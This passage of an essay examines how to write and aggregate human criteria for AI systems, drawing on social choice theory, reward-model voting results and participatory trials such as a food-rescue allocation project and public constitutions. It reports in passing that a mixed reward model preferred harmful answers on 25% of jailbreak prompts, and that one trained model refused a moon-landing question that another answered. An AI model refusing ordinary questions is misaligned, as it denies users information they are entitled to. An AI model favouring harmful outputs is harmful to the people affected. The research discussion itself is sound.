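disagreement = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*)

Here *P*(*y*) is the share of judges who reach verdict *y*. With twelve judges and two possible verdicts, full agreement gives 0, an even split gives 1, and an eleven-to-one split gives 0.41.

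One remedy was to rewrite the rules. A single model judged each case twelve times, using a different method of legal interpretation each time, some based closely on the text and others on its purpose. Another model then revised the five most disputed rules to reduce disagreement between the verdicts. On 5,000 new cases, average disagreement on each rule fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

That is a large improvement, but part of it may come from weakening the rules. One original rule required every response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the revised rule only forbids promoting or condoning them. A soup recipe clearly satisfies the revised rule, but readers could disagree about whether it satisfies the original. Most of the seven people who reviewed the final revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, even though the duty to oppose cruelty was gone. He and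 colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements don't guarantee that a rule matches what its author intended.

The other remedy was to keep the rules unchanged and tell all five models which method of interpretation to use. This usually reduced disagreement on the five rules that divided the models most. Many methods helped with some rules but only a few helped with others, so someone still has to choose a method for each rule.

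### More detail or more judgement

Lawmakers face the same choice between precise rules and broad standards. The charity could ban cooked food that has spent two hours above 5°C, or ban food that could make someone ill. The first is easy to check but doesn't cover undeclared nuts. The second covers them, but leaves the reader to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Caputo draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who said it is hard to write rules for the future because of "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". The charity doesn't know what will happen next year and hasn't decided what it would want in every case. More detail can help only with situations that someone has foreseen and made up their mind about. In other situations, Hart says, judges have to balance competing interests in light of the circumstances.

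There is some evidence that detailed criteria work better. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents manage resources. Agents told to be helpful, honest and harmless scored 0.249. Agents given seven specific rules in a strict order, such as depositing resources immediately, scored 0.556, and their results varied less. But seven rules is a short list, so this supports specific criteria more than long ones. The seven rules also came from repeated testing and revision. A constitution that a language model wrote in one attempt scored only 0.332, which suggests that an AI may not formalise a criterion well without testing it.

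The main argument for judgement is that a rule can give a bad result in a case its author never imagined. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic accepts that specific rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test. It still relies mainly on judgement, because a model may apply rules poorly in unanticipated situations or follow them too rigidly. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues give this approach some support, since adding reasons to examples of good behaviour made the examples much more effective.

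Relying on judgement can hide how values are weighted. Spizzirri points out that when a constitution leaves a conflict between two values unresolved, training still produces some weighting of them, which even the designers can't see. Broad standards are workable in law partly because courts follow precedent and can be overruled by other courts. He et al. note that AI training lacks comparable protections, which makes vague rules riskier there than in law.

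A system of precedent could also combine the two remedies. Caputo discusses Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy from earlier cases, in which people can agree on a decision without agreeing on the theory behind it. The charity could keep a few firm rules about food safety, explain its purpose in a page, and record each difficult decision and the reasons for it. The AI would look up similar cases instead of keeping track of hundreds of rules at once. Old decisions can conflict too, so someone would have to review them and overturn the bad ones.

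This seems better than having an AI extend the list indefinitely. Language models have made long specifications easy to write, but every new rule still needs testing against the old ones.

### Comparing the remedies directly

Researchers could ask a group such as the charity's staff to agree on verdicts for several hundred cases, including unusual ones, and hide the cases and verdicts from everyone who writes the specifications. Separate teams would express the same criterion as one sentence, a page with reasons, 50 rules, 400 rules, or a page with a file of decided cases. Several models would apply each version to the hidden cases, both with the text in the prompt and after training on it. The researchers would count serious mistakes separately from trivial ones.

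If the 400 rules worked best even in cases their writers hadn't foreseen, more detail would be worth adding. If they worked best only in familiar cases and did far worse than the alternatives in strange ones, the charity should keep its rules few and rely on judgement for the rest. The researchers should also add rules one at a time and retest the earlier ones, since a specification has become too long when fixing one mistake regularly causes another. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether the length at which this happens is changing.

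## What theory says about combining many people's criteria

Suppose an AI has perfectly formalised the criteria of three people at the food charity who disagree about where to send a load of bread. The manager cares most about need. The driver refuses the long trip to the pantry and prefers the needier of the two nearby sites. The donor wants to help children first and families second.

| | Pantry | Shelter | School club |
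|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Driver | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Donor | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

The manager and the donor prefer the pantry to the shelter. The manager and the driver prefer the shelter to the school club. But the driver and the donor prefer the school club to the pantry, so the majority preferences form a circle, called a *Condorcet cycle*. Each person's preferences are consistent, yet no AI can give each option a score that agrees with the majority on every pair.

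Voting in rounds only hides the problem. If the group first compares the pantry with the shelter, the school club wins the final round. A different first round produces a different winner, so whoever sets the order decides where the bread goes. If three people rank three options at random, the chance of a circle is 1 in 18, and it rises with the number of options.

Voting theorists have designed many ways to break these circles. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example in which a rule called ranked pairs ignores the majority preference with the smallest margin. Other rules produce different rankings from the same votes. In the bread example all the margins are equal, so ranked pairs would need a tie-break.

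### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. Arrow considered rules that turn several people's rankings of at least three options into one group ranking, and asked for four things:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- The group ranking covers all the options and contains no circles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
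- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Only a dictatorship, a rule that follows one fixed person's preferences whatever the others want, satisfies all four conditions. An AI that needs a single objective and has only people's rankings must therefore either break one of the conditions or follow one person's preferences. More intelligence doesn't help, because satisfying all four conditions without a dictator is logically impossible.

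Some of these conditions are easier to give up than others. The first requires a rule that can handle any disagreement, but real disagreements often have more structure. Suppose people differ only about *k*, the weight on poverty in the charity's formula, and each person likes a value less the further it is from their favourite. Majority preference then can't run in a circle, and the middle favourite beats every other value. If the three favourites are 0.5, 1 and 4, the group settles on 1. This result tends to fail when people differ in several ways at once, as the manager, the driver and the donor do.

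Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule sees only rankings. If the AI knows how strongly people feel, it has more to work with.

### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi, another economist, reached a more encouraging result in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences follow the standard axioms of expected utility, so that a utility function can represent their choices between gambles. He assumed that the group's preferences follow the same axioms, that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum:

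*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + a constant

(If the group must also side with any unanimous preference, the weights can be positive.) According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, this is the usual technical argument for giving an AI that serves many people one combined utility function. They reply that even someone who accepts the weighted sum as an ideal may do better with other rules in practice.

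The theorem doesn't supply the weights. In the next table, the manager's score of 9 for the shelter means the manager is indifferent between the shelter for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of the pantry and a 10% chance of the school club.

| | Pantry | Shelter | School club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Driver | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Donor | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | **19** | 12 |
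| Total with the donor's numbers doubled | 20 | 19 | **22** |

Adding up the numbers breaks the circle, and the shelter wins. But doubling the donor's numbers makes the school club win, even though it wouldn't change any choice the donor makes, including choices between gambles. The donor's choices therefore can't show which total is right. Someone has to decide how much a point for the donor is worth compared with a point for the driver. Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 10, as the table does, is one such decision. It assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, which would be a poor assumption if one of the three were going hungry.

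The assumption about probabilities matters too. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) studies an AI that serves two people with different beliefs. It shows that fixed weights can leave both people worse off, by their own estimates, than a deal that shifts weight towards whoever predicts better. Each prefers that deal because each expects to be the better predictor. Suppose they start with equal weights, and one thinks there is an 80% chance of snow while the other thinks 20%. If it snows, the weights become 80% and 20%. Both would have agreed to this, though it seems odd that being right about the weather should give someone more say over who eats. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concludes that when people differ in patience, the combined reward must depend on the past as well as the present.

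*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) notes that economists still argue about the theorem's ethical meaning. One well-known objection, from Peter Diamond, is about fairness. If two equally hungry people want the last meal, a sum with equal weights gives the same score to tossing a coin as to always giving the meal to the same person, but most people would toss the coin.

### What reward models do with disagreement

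Developers often combine preferences without choosing a rule for doing so. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, many raters compare pairs of answers and the developers fit one reward model to all the comparisons. This method treats disagreement among raters as noise around a shared opinion.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this procedure follows an eighteenth-century voting rule, the *Borda count*. In elections, the rule gives each candidate a point for every rival that a voter ranks below them. For a reward model, the equivalent is:

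Borda score of *a* = average, over the other answers *b*, of the share of raters who prefer *a* to *b*

The rewards rank the answers exactly by Borda score if there are unlimited comparisons, every pair appears equally often, and the model can give each answer any reward. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. When the model fits as well as possible, the average win rate it predicts for each answer equals the real one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards rank the answers in the same order as their real win rates. In the bread example, every option wins half of its comparisons, so all three get the same reward and the rewards don't show the disagreement.

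The Borda count can pick a bad option because it ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose including the information annoys each of 80 well-off students by 1 point and benefits each of 20 poorer students by 50 points. Including it gains 920 points overall, but the students prefer leaving it out by 80 to 20, so training teaches the chatbot to omit it.

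The result also depends on which answers the raters see. Suppose three people prefer the pantry to the shelter and two prefer the shelter, so the pantry wins. The AI then adds a third plan, a slower route to the shelter, and everyone ranks it just below the faster one. With two points for first place and one for second, the pantry gets 6 points, the shelter 7 and the slower route 2. The shelter now wins, although nobody has changed their mind. This could easily happen in training, because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but developers must then decide how to measure closeness.

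People can also exploit the rule. If the pantry's three supporters pretend to prefer the slower route to the faster one, the pantry wins again with 6 points, against 5 for the slower route and 4 for the faster.

The Borda count has the advantage of favouring answers most people find acceptable over ones that divide them, though critics think this makes the results bland. It also works less well when raters are judging different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A reward model trained on both sets preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. This cut the figure to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to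 66%.

Better fitting methods can't fully recover strength of preference from the same comparisons. If raters split evenly between two answers, they might all be nearly indifferent, or they might form two camps with strong opposing views. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always show which answer has the higher average utility. But collecting slightly more information can help a lot. Halpern and colleagues report that under some assumptions, two comparisons from each person reveal enough about the mix of preferences to optimise for any measure of group welfare, and that response times also carry information. These methods still need a way to put different people's preferences on one scale.

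Another option is to keep the comparisons and change the rule. *Nash learning* trains a model whose answers do at least as well as any alternative when the whole population compares them. In the bread example, it would choose each site a third of the time, which is sensible for a disagreement that comes up every week. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the factor by which a method's average utility can fall below the best possible. In the worst case, this factor is about half as large for Nash learning as for the standard method, and no rule using the same information can do much better than Nash learning. When the standard method must also keep the new model close to the old one, as developers usually require, the factor can be unlimited.

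### Reward models that overrule everyone

Voting theorists judge voting rules by *axioms*, properties that any reasonable rule should have. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) applied two axioms to reward models that add up weighted features of an answer. The first is unanimity: if everyone prefers one answer to another, it should get the higher reward. The second is majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can express that ranking, the rewards should follow it. Ge and colleagues proved that the standard training method and a wide range of similar methods can violate both axioms, even though every standard voting rule respects unanimity.

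This happens because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons. If many comparisons involve large differences in, say, accuracy, training sets the weights mainly to fit those. The weights may then get a small difference in clarity backwards, even if everyone agrees about it. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. The rule fills the ranking from the top, preferring answers that win the most majority contests, and never overrules a unanimous preference.

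More flexible reward models don't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width. They treat the principles in a constitution as the voters, so an answer could be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still earn a higher reward. They also found that, under some assumptions, unanimity holds if the comparisons cover all kinds of difference evenly and the differences are equally large. Developers could reduce the problem by choosing their comparisons carefully, although majority consistency can fail even then.

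In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) instead add a correction to each answer's reward and look for the smallest corrections that satisfy the axioms. Where majority preferences form cycles, they drop enough preferences to break every cycle, but never drop a unanimous preference. The corrections apply only to answers that people have already compared, so a developer can't use them on new answers. A version that improves the underlying weights reduced axiom violations by 16% on real preference data, compared with standard training.

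I see these theorems more as warnings than as descriptions of current models, because they show that a failure can occur but not how often it does. Most of them also assume fixed features, whereas developers often train the features along with the weights.

### How much communication agreement takes

People might avoid voting by talking until they agree. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start with the same beliefs and know each other's current estimates can't agree to disagree. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) drops the assumption of shared starting beliefs and asks how much communication people would need to reach agreement.

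This model has *N* agents, who may be people or AIs, and *M* objectives. Each objective gives a value from 0 to 1 to each of the *D* possible states of the world. For the charity, one objective might be the share of food that people eat while it is fresh. The agents don't know the true state, so they exchange messages about the value they expect each objective to have. They agree if, for every objective, any two agents' estimates differ by at most ε, with a probability of failure below δ.

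Nayebi proves a lower bound, which is the communication that some cases require however cleverly the agents talk:

at least on the order of *M N*² log(1/ε) bits

The upper bound is the number of messages that is always enough for ideally rational agents:

at most on the order of *M N*² *D* + *M*³*N*⁷ ÷ (ε²δ²) messages

| | Lower bound | First part of upper bound | Second part of upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
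| Twice as many objectives (*M*) | × 2 | × 2 | × 8 |
| Twice as many agents (*N*) | × 4 | × 4 | × 128 |

Going from 10 staff to 1,000 local residents would multiply the lower bound by 10,000. The number of states, *D*, can be an even bigger problem, because 20 yes-or-no facts already give about a million states. Nayebi proves that for one natural class of methods, in which each message changes beliefs only gradually, the required communication also grows in proportion to *D*, unless the agents start with the same beliefs.

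Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. This follows if the number of objectives is enormous, for example if every state of the world needs its own, but not from the formula alone, since doubling *M* only doubles the lower bound. The bound also describes the worst cases and assumes that every pair of agents must agree. A charity could reduce the number of pairs by asking a representative group of 20 people instead of all 1,000 residents. Nayebi emphasises that approximate agreement on a few objectives remains feasible, and advised developers in a June 2026 talk to "pick small objective sets".

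The calculations look much worse for agents with limited computing power. Even for two agents, one objective and very loose tolerances, Nayebi's bound exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. But that figure is an upper bound for one method, which makes the agents imitate perfect reasoners, so it doesn't show that two people need that long to agree.

The analysis has a more basic limit in what it can tell us about conflicting values, because its agents all know the objectives and disagree only about the state of the world. The manager, the driver and the donor could agree on how many people each delivery would feed, how long it would take and how many children it would reach, and still rank the three sites differently. Nayebi's bounds measure how hard it is to settle the facts, but settling them would not remove the circle.

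### Ways out

One alternative to a sum is a bargain. The best-known solution, due to John Nash, looks at what each person would get if talks failed and chooses the option that maximises the product of everyone's gains. Suppose the charity would have to throw the bread away, which all three rate at −10. The products are then:

- pantry: 20 × 10 × 15 = 3,000
- shelter: 19 × 20 × 10 = 3,800
- school club: 10 × 12 × 20 = 2,400

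The shelter wins, and doubling the donor's numbers now makes no difference, because it doubles all three products. Bargaining therefore avoids comparing one person's points with another's. However, it favours people who have a good alternative to a deal. If the donor could give the bread to another charity and rates that at 4, the donor would reject the shelter, and the school club would win by 720 to 200. People who take no part in the bargaining, such as those who eat the bread, have no influence. Bargaining suits companies or governments that must agree to build an AI together, which is roughly the situation in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), where two parties with different beliefs build one machine. It is much less attractive as an account of what is fair.

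Developers can avoid some conflicts, such as those over emoji use, by giving people separate specifications. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a few common components of preference and then estimate each user's mix of them from a handful of choices. They also warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. But separate specifications can't settle where to send one load of bread. Even if each person had their own AI, the AIs would have to bargain or vote over that.

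A group can also agree on limits and leave the rest open. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, proposes a floor of properties that no system may violate, with plenty of room for different values above it. The manager, the driver and the donor would all forbid deliveries of spoiled food. This approach fits well with the limited specifications of the second view, and people have to agree on much less. They may still disagree about where to set a limit, but majority voting usually works for choosing a single number. But if all three sites are within the limits, the AI still needs some way to pick one.

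People who will never agree about the bread might still agree on a procedure, such as taking turns, voting or drawing lots. If they draw lots to decide whose ranking to follow, nobody gains by lying, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this as its main example of a rule with that property. However, the draw can also choose something that almost everyone hates. Arrow's theorem applies to procedures too, so any voting rule will sometimes fail, but people can decide in advance which kind of failure they mind least. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues for using such procedures to give the public collective control over AI. It points out that work on constitutional AI usually takes the constitution as given, which in practice may mean that a company's board decides what goes into it.

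For shared decisions, combining limits everyone accepts with a procedure for settling conflicts seems most promising, because neither requires measuring one person's satisfaction against another's. In the first stage of the plan, the AI could formalise each person's criterion, find the limits they share and show them where their criteria conflict, but its specification would have to include a rule, chosen by the people themselves, for settling those conflicts.

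## What happened when groups set the criteria

In the 412 Food Rescue project, people who disagreed about priorities also helped choose how much each side's opinion would count. The project is the fullest small-scale trial of the two-stage plan, because Lee and colleagues turned the participants' priorities into an algorithm and then tested its decisions. Later trials have involved more people, but most cover only the first stage.

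### Models that vote on donations

The participants built 23 models: three from the charity's staff, eight from organisations that receive food, six from volunteers and six from donors. When a donation comes in, each model ranks the eligible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings.

All but one of the participants who discussed the voting thought that some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Lee and colleagues divided each group's votes equally among its members, so each staff member had about 15 votes out of 100 and each donor had fewer than two. Even the donors favoured this very unequal split, because the staff know the whole system and a donor's part ends when the food leaves the building.

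The researchers then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had done.

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

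A Gini index of 0 means that every organisation gets the same number of donations, and 100 means that one gets them all. Choosing recipients at random scored 32. The algorithm spread the food more evenly than the dispatchers had and sent more of it to poor areas, yet its typical trip was slightly shorter, so the dispatchers' habits had been worsening both the distribution and the trip length.

This was only a replay, so nobody had to find drivers for the new trips. The researchers also didn't compare the algorithm with a formula the manager had written alone, which might have done just as well. The results are therefore better evidence for having an explicit criterion than for voting on one.

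The system is meant to show a dispatcher the top 12 recipients, with each group's average ranking, and let the dispatcher make the final choice. Building the models was useful even before anyone relied on them. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some gave recipients' needs as much weight. However, one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and access to food.

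### Principles that both sides accept

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant.

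A program sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then scored each statement by its *group-aware consensus*:

consensus = share of the first group that agrees × share of the second group that agrees

They kept statements that scored above about 0.72. Suppose 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one want a chatbot to avoid all jokes about religion. About 72% of all participants agree, but the statement scores only 0.36, so it fails. A statement supported by 86% of each group scores 0.74 and passes.

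Caputo objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. It is much stricter than an ordinary majority, which answers part of the objection, but people who reject a principle still have to live with it. The process also reaches consensus partly by leaving out whatever the groups disagree about.

The researchers chose the cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, so that training would be more likely to work. They did not base it on how much agreement is enough. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded each one as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

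They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two documents shared about half of their ideas, but the public's constitution emphasised objectivity and accessibility more. The models did equally well at mathematics and language, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. For harmlessness, they slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution, by 22 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

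When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained the evidence and the other model refused to answer. But the public's model reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well, probably because it more often declined to take sides. The participants may have wanted this, since a person can hold strong opinions and still want a chatbot to be impartial.

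Since everything else in training was the same, the constitution seems to have changed the model's behaviour. But the researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed it, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow particular principles.

### Values instead of opinions

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argued in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that principles chosen this way are often too vague to guide an AI. One such principle is to choose the response with "the most good qualities". They proposed the moral graph instead and tried it with 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Edelman and colleagues later used the moral graph as their main example of a thick model of value.

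Each participant chose one of three questions, about abortion, a boy who won't do his homework, or the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January 2021. GPT-4 turned each interview into a *values card*, a list of what the person pays attention to when making such a choice. It also wrote stories in which someone moved from one value to another, to help participants judge which was wiser. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, each pointing from one value to another that most participants considered wiser.

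To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by their links. If some people judge value B wiser than value A, and others judge value C wiser than B, both judgements raise C's rank. In the discussion of abortion, the most common value among women who had considered an abortion rose in the ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers counted votes instead. This is weak evidence that the method can find relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts, since it comes from one value on one topic.

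Klingefjord and colleagues think that many conflicts are illusory and disappear once people explain the concerns behind their slogans. Participants left a conflict unresolved only about 4% of the time. But GPT-4 wrote the stories they judged so that each change in values looked like a gain in wisdom, and some of the agreement may be due to the storytelling. The researchers acknowledge that the model could bias the results. One test would be to have GPT-4 write each story in reverse and see whether people agreed with that too.

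### Keeping more than one answer

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, tried to represent disagreement instead of resolving it. They asked 100 US residents for their views on abortion policy and used a language model to turn the answers into five statements.

1. The model writes a statement that a fifth of the participants, 20 people, would all rate highly.
2. It predicts how much each participant would like the statement and assigns it to the 20 who would like it most.
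3. It repeats this with the remaining participants until everyone has a statement.

The researchers proved that if the model did these jobs perfectly, the result would not neglect any sizeable group with a shared view. More exactly, no group of 20 people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating their assigned statements below that level.

A new sample of 100 people then judged the five statements. After the researchers matched each person to one statement, 84 people said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one person felt less than well represented. This is impressive for such a divisive subject, especially since the model had not been given these people's opinions when it wrote the statements.

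Real models make mistakes, so Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, proved a version of the guarantee that weakens gradually as the errors grow. Their method also gives each view space in proportion to its support, because two statements of equal length would be misleading if nine people held one view and one person held the opposite view.

The five statements still have to be turned into a specification. A chatbot could present all five to someone who asks about abortion, but a charity has to choose one place to send each load of bread.

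More recently, *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposed recording disagreement in the specification itself. Using a Danish national AI model as its example, the paper suggests marking each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include the main wording and at least one minority version, along with who supported it and why. The AI could explain the positions, use the main version by default or refer the question to a person. The record of supporters would also show whether the same people lose every time.

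Beltoft and colleagues tested the process only on simulated agents. The constitution remained stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided three quarters of the committee making the decisions acted in good faith. That condition probably explains much of the stability, and a simulation can't show whether a real minority would feel heard.

### Comparing a company's document with people's judgements

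OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to revise the Model Spec, which was already in use. About 1,000 people in 19 countries were given between 5 and 20 prompts each. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices, without reading the Spec. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and the researchers looked for differences between its rankings and the participants'.

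The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The main disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may make the Spec look better than it is, because the model had already been trained on data about human preferences and could have agreed with people for that reason. Having the model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributed.

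OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes. In one, a reasoning model proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. This is almost exactly the first stage of the plan. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the AI to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but it can handle far more people.

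OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't report whether the changes affected its models' behaviour.

### What survived the process

The trials differ most in what they did with disagreement and in how they checked the result.

| Trial | Disagreement in the result | Who rewrote people's views | Whether people recognised the result | Change in the AI's behaviour |
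|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food donations | Kept, as separate models that vote | Nobody, though a program fitted most of the models | Mostly yes | Yes, in a replay |
| Public constitution | Mostly left out | Researchers | Not reported | Yes, modest |
| Moral graph | Mostly resolved | GPT-4 | Mostly yes | Not tested |
| Five statements on abortion | Kept | A language model | Yes, in a new sample | Not tested |
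| Model Spec survey | Largely set aside | Researchers and a reasoning model | Not checked | Not reported |

Some losses are easy to miss because the final document doesn't record them. In the public constitution project, the researchers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a constitution can't give a chatbot the ability to do that. Removing it was reasonable for training, but the statement also expressed a view about what AI should do, and that view was lost. Merging similar statements stopped popular ideas from counting several times but discarded possible evidence of how much people cared about them.

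Participants can catch such losses if they get to correct the draft. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes the procedure of a UK citizens' assembly that used an AI system called the Habermas Machine. Small groups wrote their opinions on a policy question, and the system drafted four statements of their common ground. The participants ranked the drafts, criticised the winner, and compared it with revised versions. Fish and colleagues mention a related study in which participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. In the moral graph study, people could edit their own values cards but not the finished graph. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check its final proposals with participants.

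The recognition figures also mean less than they seem to. The 89% who considered the moral graph fair had each seen their own value next to ones that others judged wiser and less wise, and said whether its position was fair. Someone who opposes abortion might be happy with the position of a card about finding wise mentors, but object strongly if the AI then recommended a mentor who supports abortion.

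Klingefjord and colleagues also repeated the public constitution process with a similar sample, and their own method scored higher on every relevant question about legitimacy. Participants in their method had talked one-on-one with a chatbot for 15 minutes, and that attention alone may have made them feel heard.

None of these studies asked the original participants to judge a finished AI trained on their specification. Even in the public constitution project, a separate group of paid raters compared the models.

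### Who had the last word

Organisers made many of the important choices before anyone took part. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier pilot without this filter had produced poor data. OpenAI's participants had to read English. The food project recruited people who answered an email, and it included nobody specifically because they eat the donated food.

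Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually don't know how the food reaches them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead, and the researchers hoped to include clients later. These reasons are understandable, but the people with the most at stake had only indirect influence.

A project that relies on AI interviewers could match the population in age and income and still miss many of the people who most distrust AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) mentions a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI.

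The choice of questions matters too. Polis let people raise their own concerns, though the researchers supplied 21 statements to start the discussion. OpenAI chose the prompts and the possible answers, so participants had little chance to raise a problem the company hadn't thought of.

OpenAI presents this kind of feedback as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of AI. But its internal reviewers decided which changes to make, and changes to the most authoritative rules were the least likely to succeed. Beltoft and colleagues distinguish consulting people from giving them power, and by that distinction the survey was a consultation. OpenAI replies that people judged individual answers without considering wider effects. For example, a political message may be harmless in one conversation but dangerous if an AI sends personalised versions to millions of people. That is a good reason for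 further discussion and expert advice, but it doesn't explain why the company should have the final say.

Participants in the food project had more power, although the staff held almost half the votes and a dispatcher could ignore the recommendation. Having the technical tools to share control doesn't guarantee that anyone will share it. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) says *WeBuildAI*'s voting method could also work for systems made from many people's models, but the researchers assembled and ran their test systems centrally.

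AI can also take over too much of the process. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI should make it easier for people to get information but shouldn't deliberate for them. By this standard, an AI can find where people disagree and explain the consequences, but it shouldn't quietly write a compromise and present it as the group's opinion.

No procedure can be completely neutral, because someone has to decide who takes part before the participants can decide anything. This is a group version of the regress that Bensinger described. Huang and colleagues respond by publishing their data, listing their choices and not claiming to speak for the American public. Beltoft and colleagues ask organisers to disclose who designed the process, on whose authority, and who holds them to account. Openness doesn't make the first choice democratic, but it lets others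 challenge that choice and run the process differently.

### A trial that could change minds

412 Food Rescue would be a good place for a more decisive test. Staff, drivers, shelters and people who eat the food could first judge a few hundred possible deliveries, and the researchers would hide their verdicts. An AI would then interview the participants and formalise their criteria and the rule they chose for settling conflicts. For six months, the charity would alternate between this specification, a formula written by the manager alone, and a capable model given only the charity's one-sentence instruction.

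The two-stage plan would gain support if the group's specification matched the hidden verdicts best and also did well on outcomes it didn't mention, such as whether drivers quit. People who had lost an argument about priorities would also need to say, after seeing months of deliveries, that they still accepted the outcome. For a chatbot, a developer could train one model on the group's specification and another on the developer's own, then have the original participants compare them blind.

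If the manager's formula or the single sentence worked just as well, formalising the group's criteria would have added little useful information, though involving the group might still make the decision more legitimate.

The researchers should also check whether the interviews changed what people wanted. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a possible method. It compares how language models influence people's views with how those views change when people discuss the issues with each other. Its data include a 2023 forum organised by Meta, in which 393 Americans discussed how chatbots should behave. If an AI's interviews regularly moved people's views in a direction that discussion with other people did not, the specification would partly reflect the interviewer's criterion, even if every participant approved the specification.
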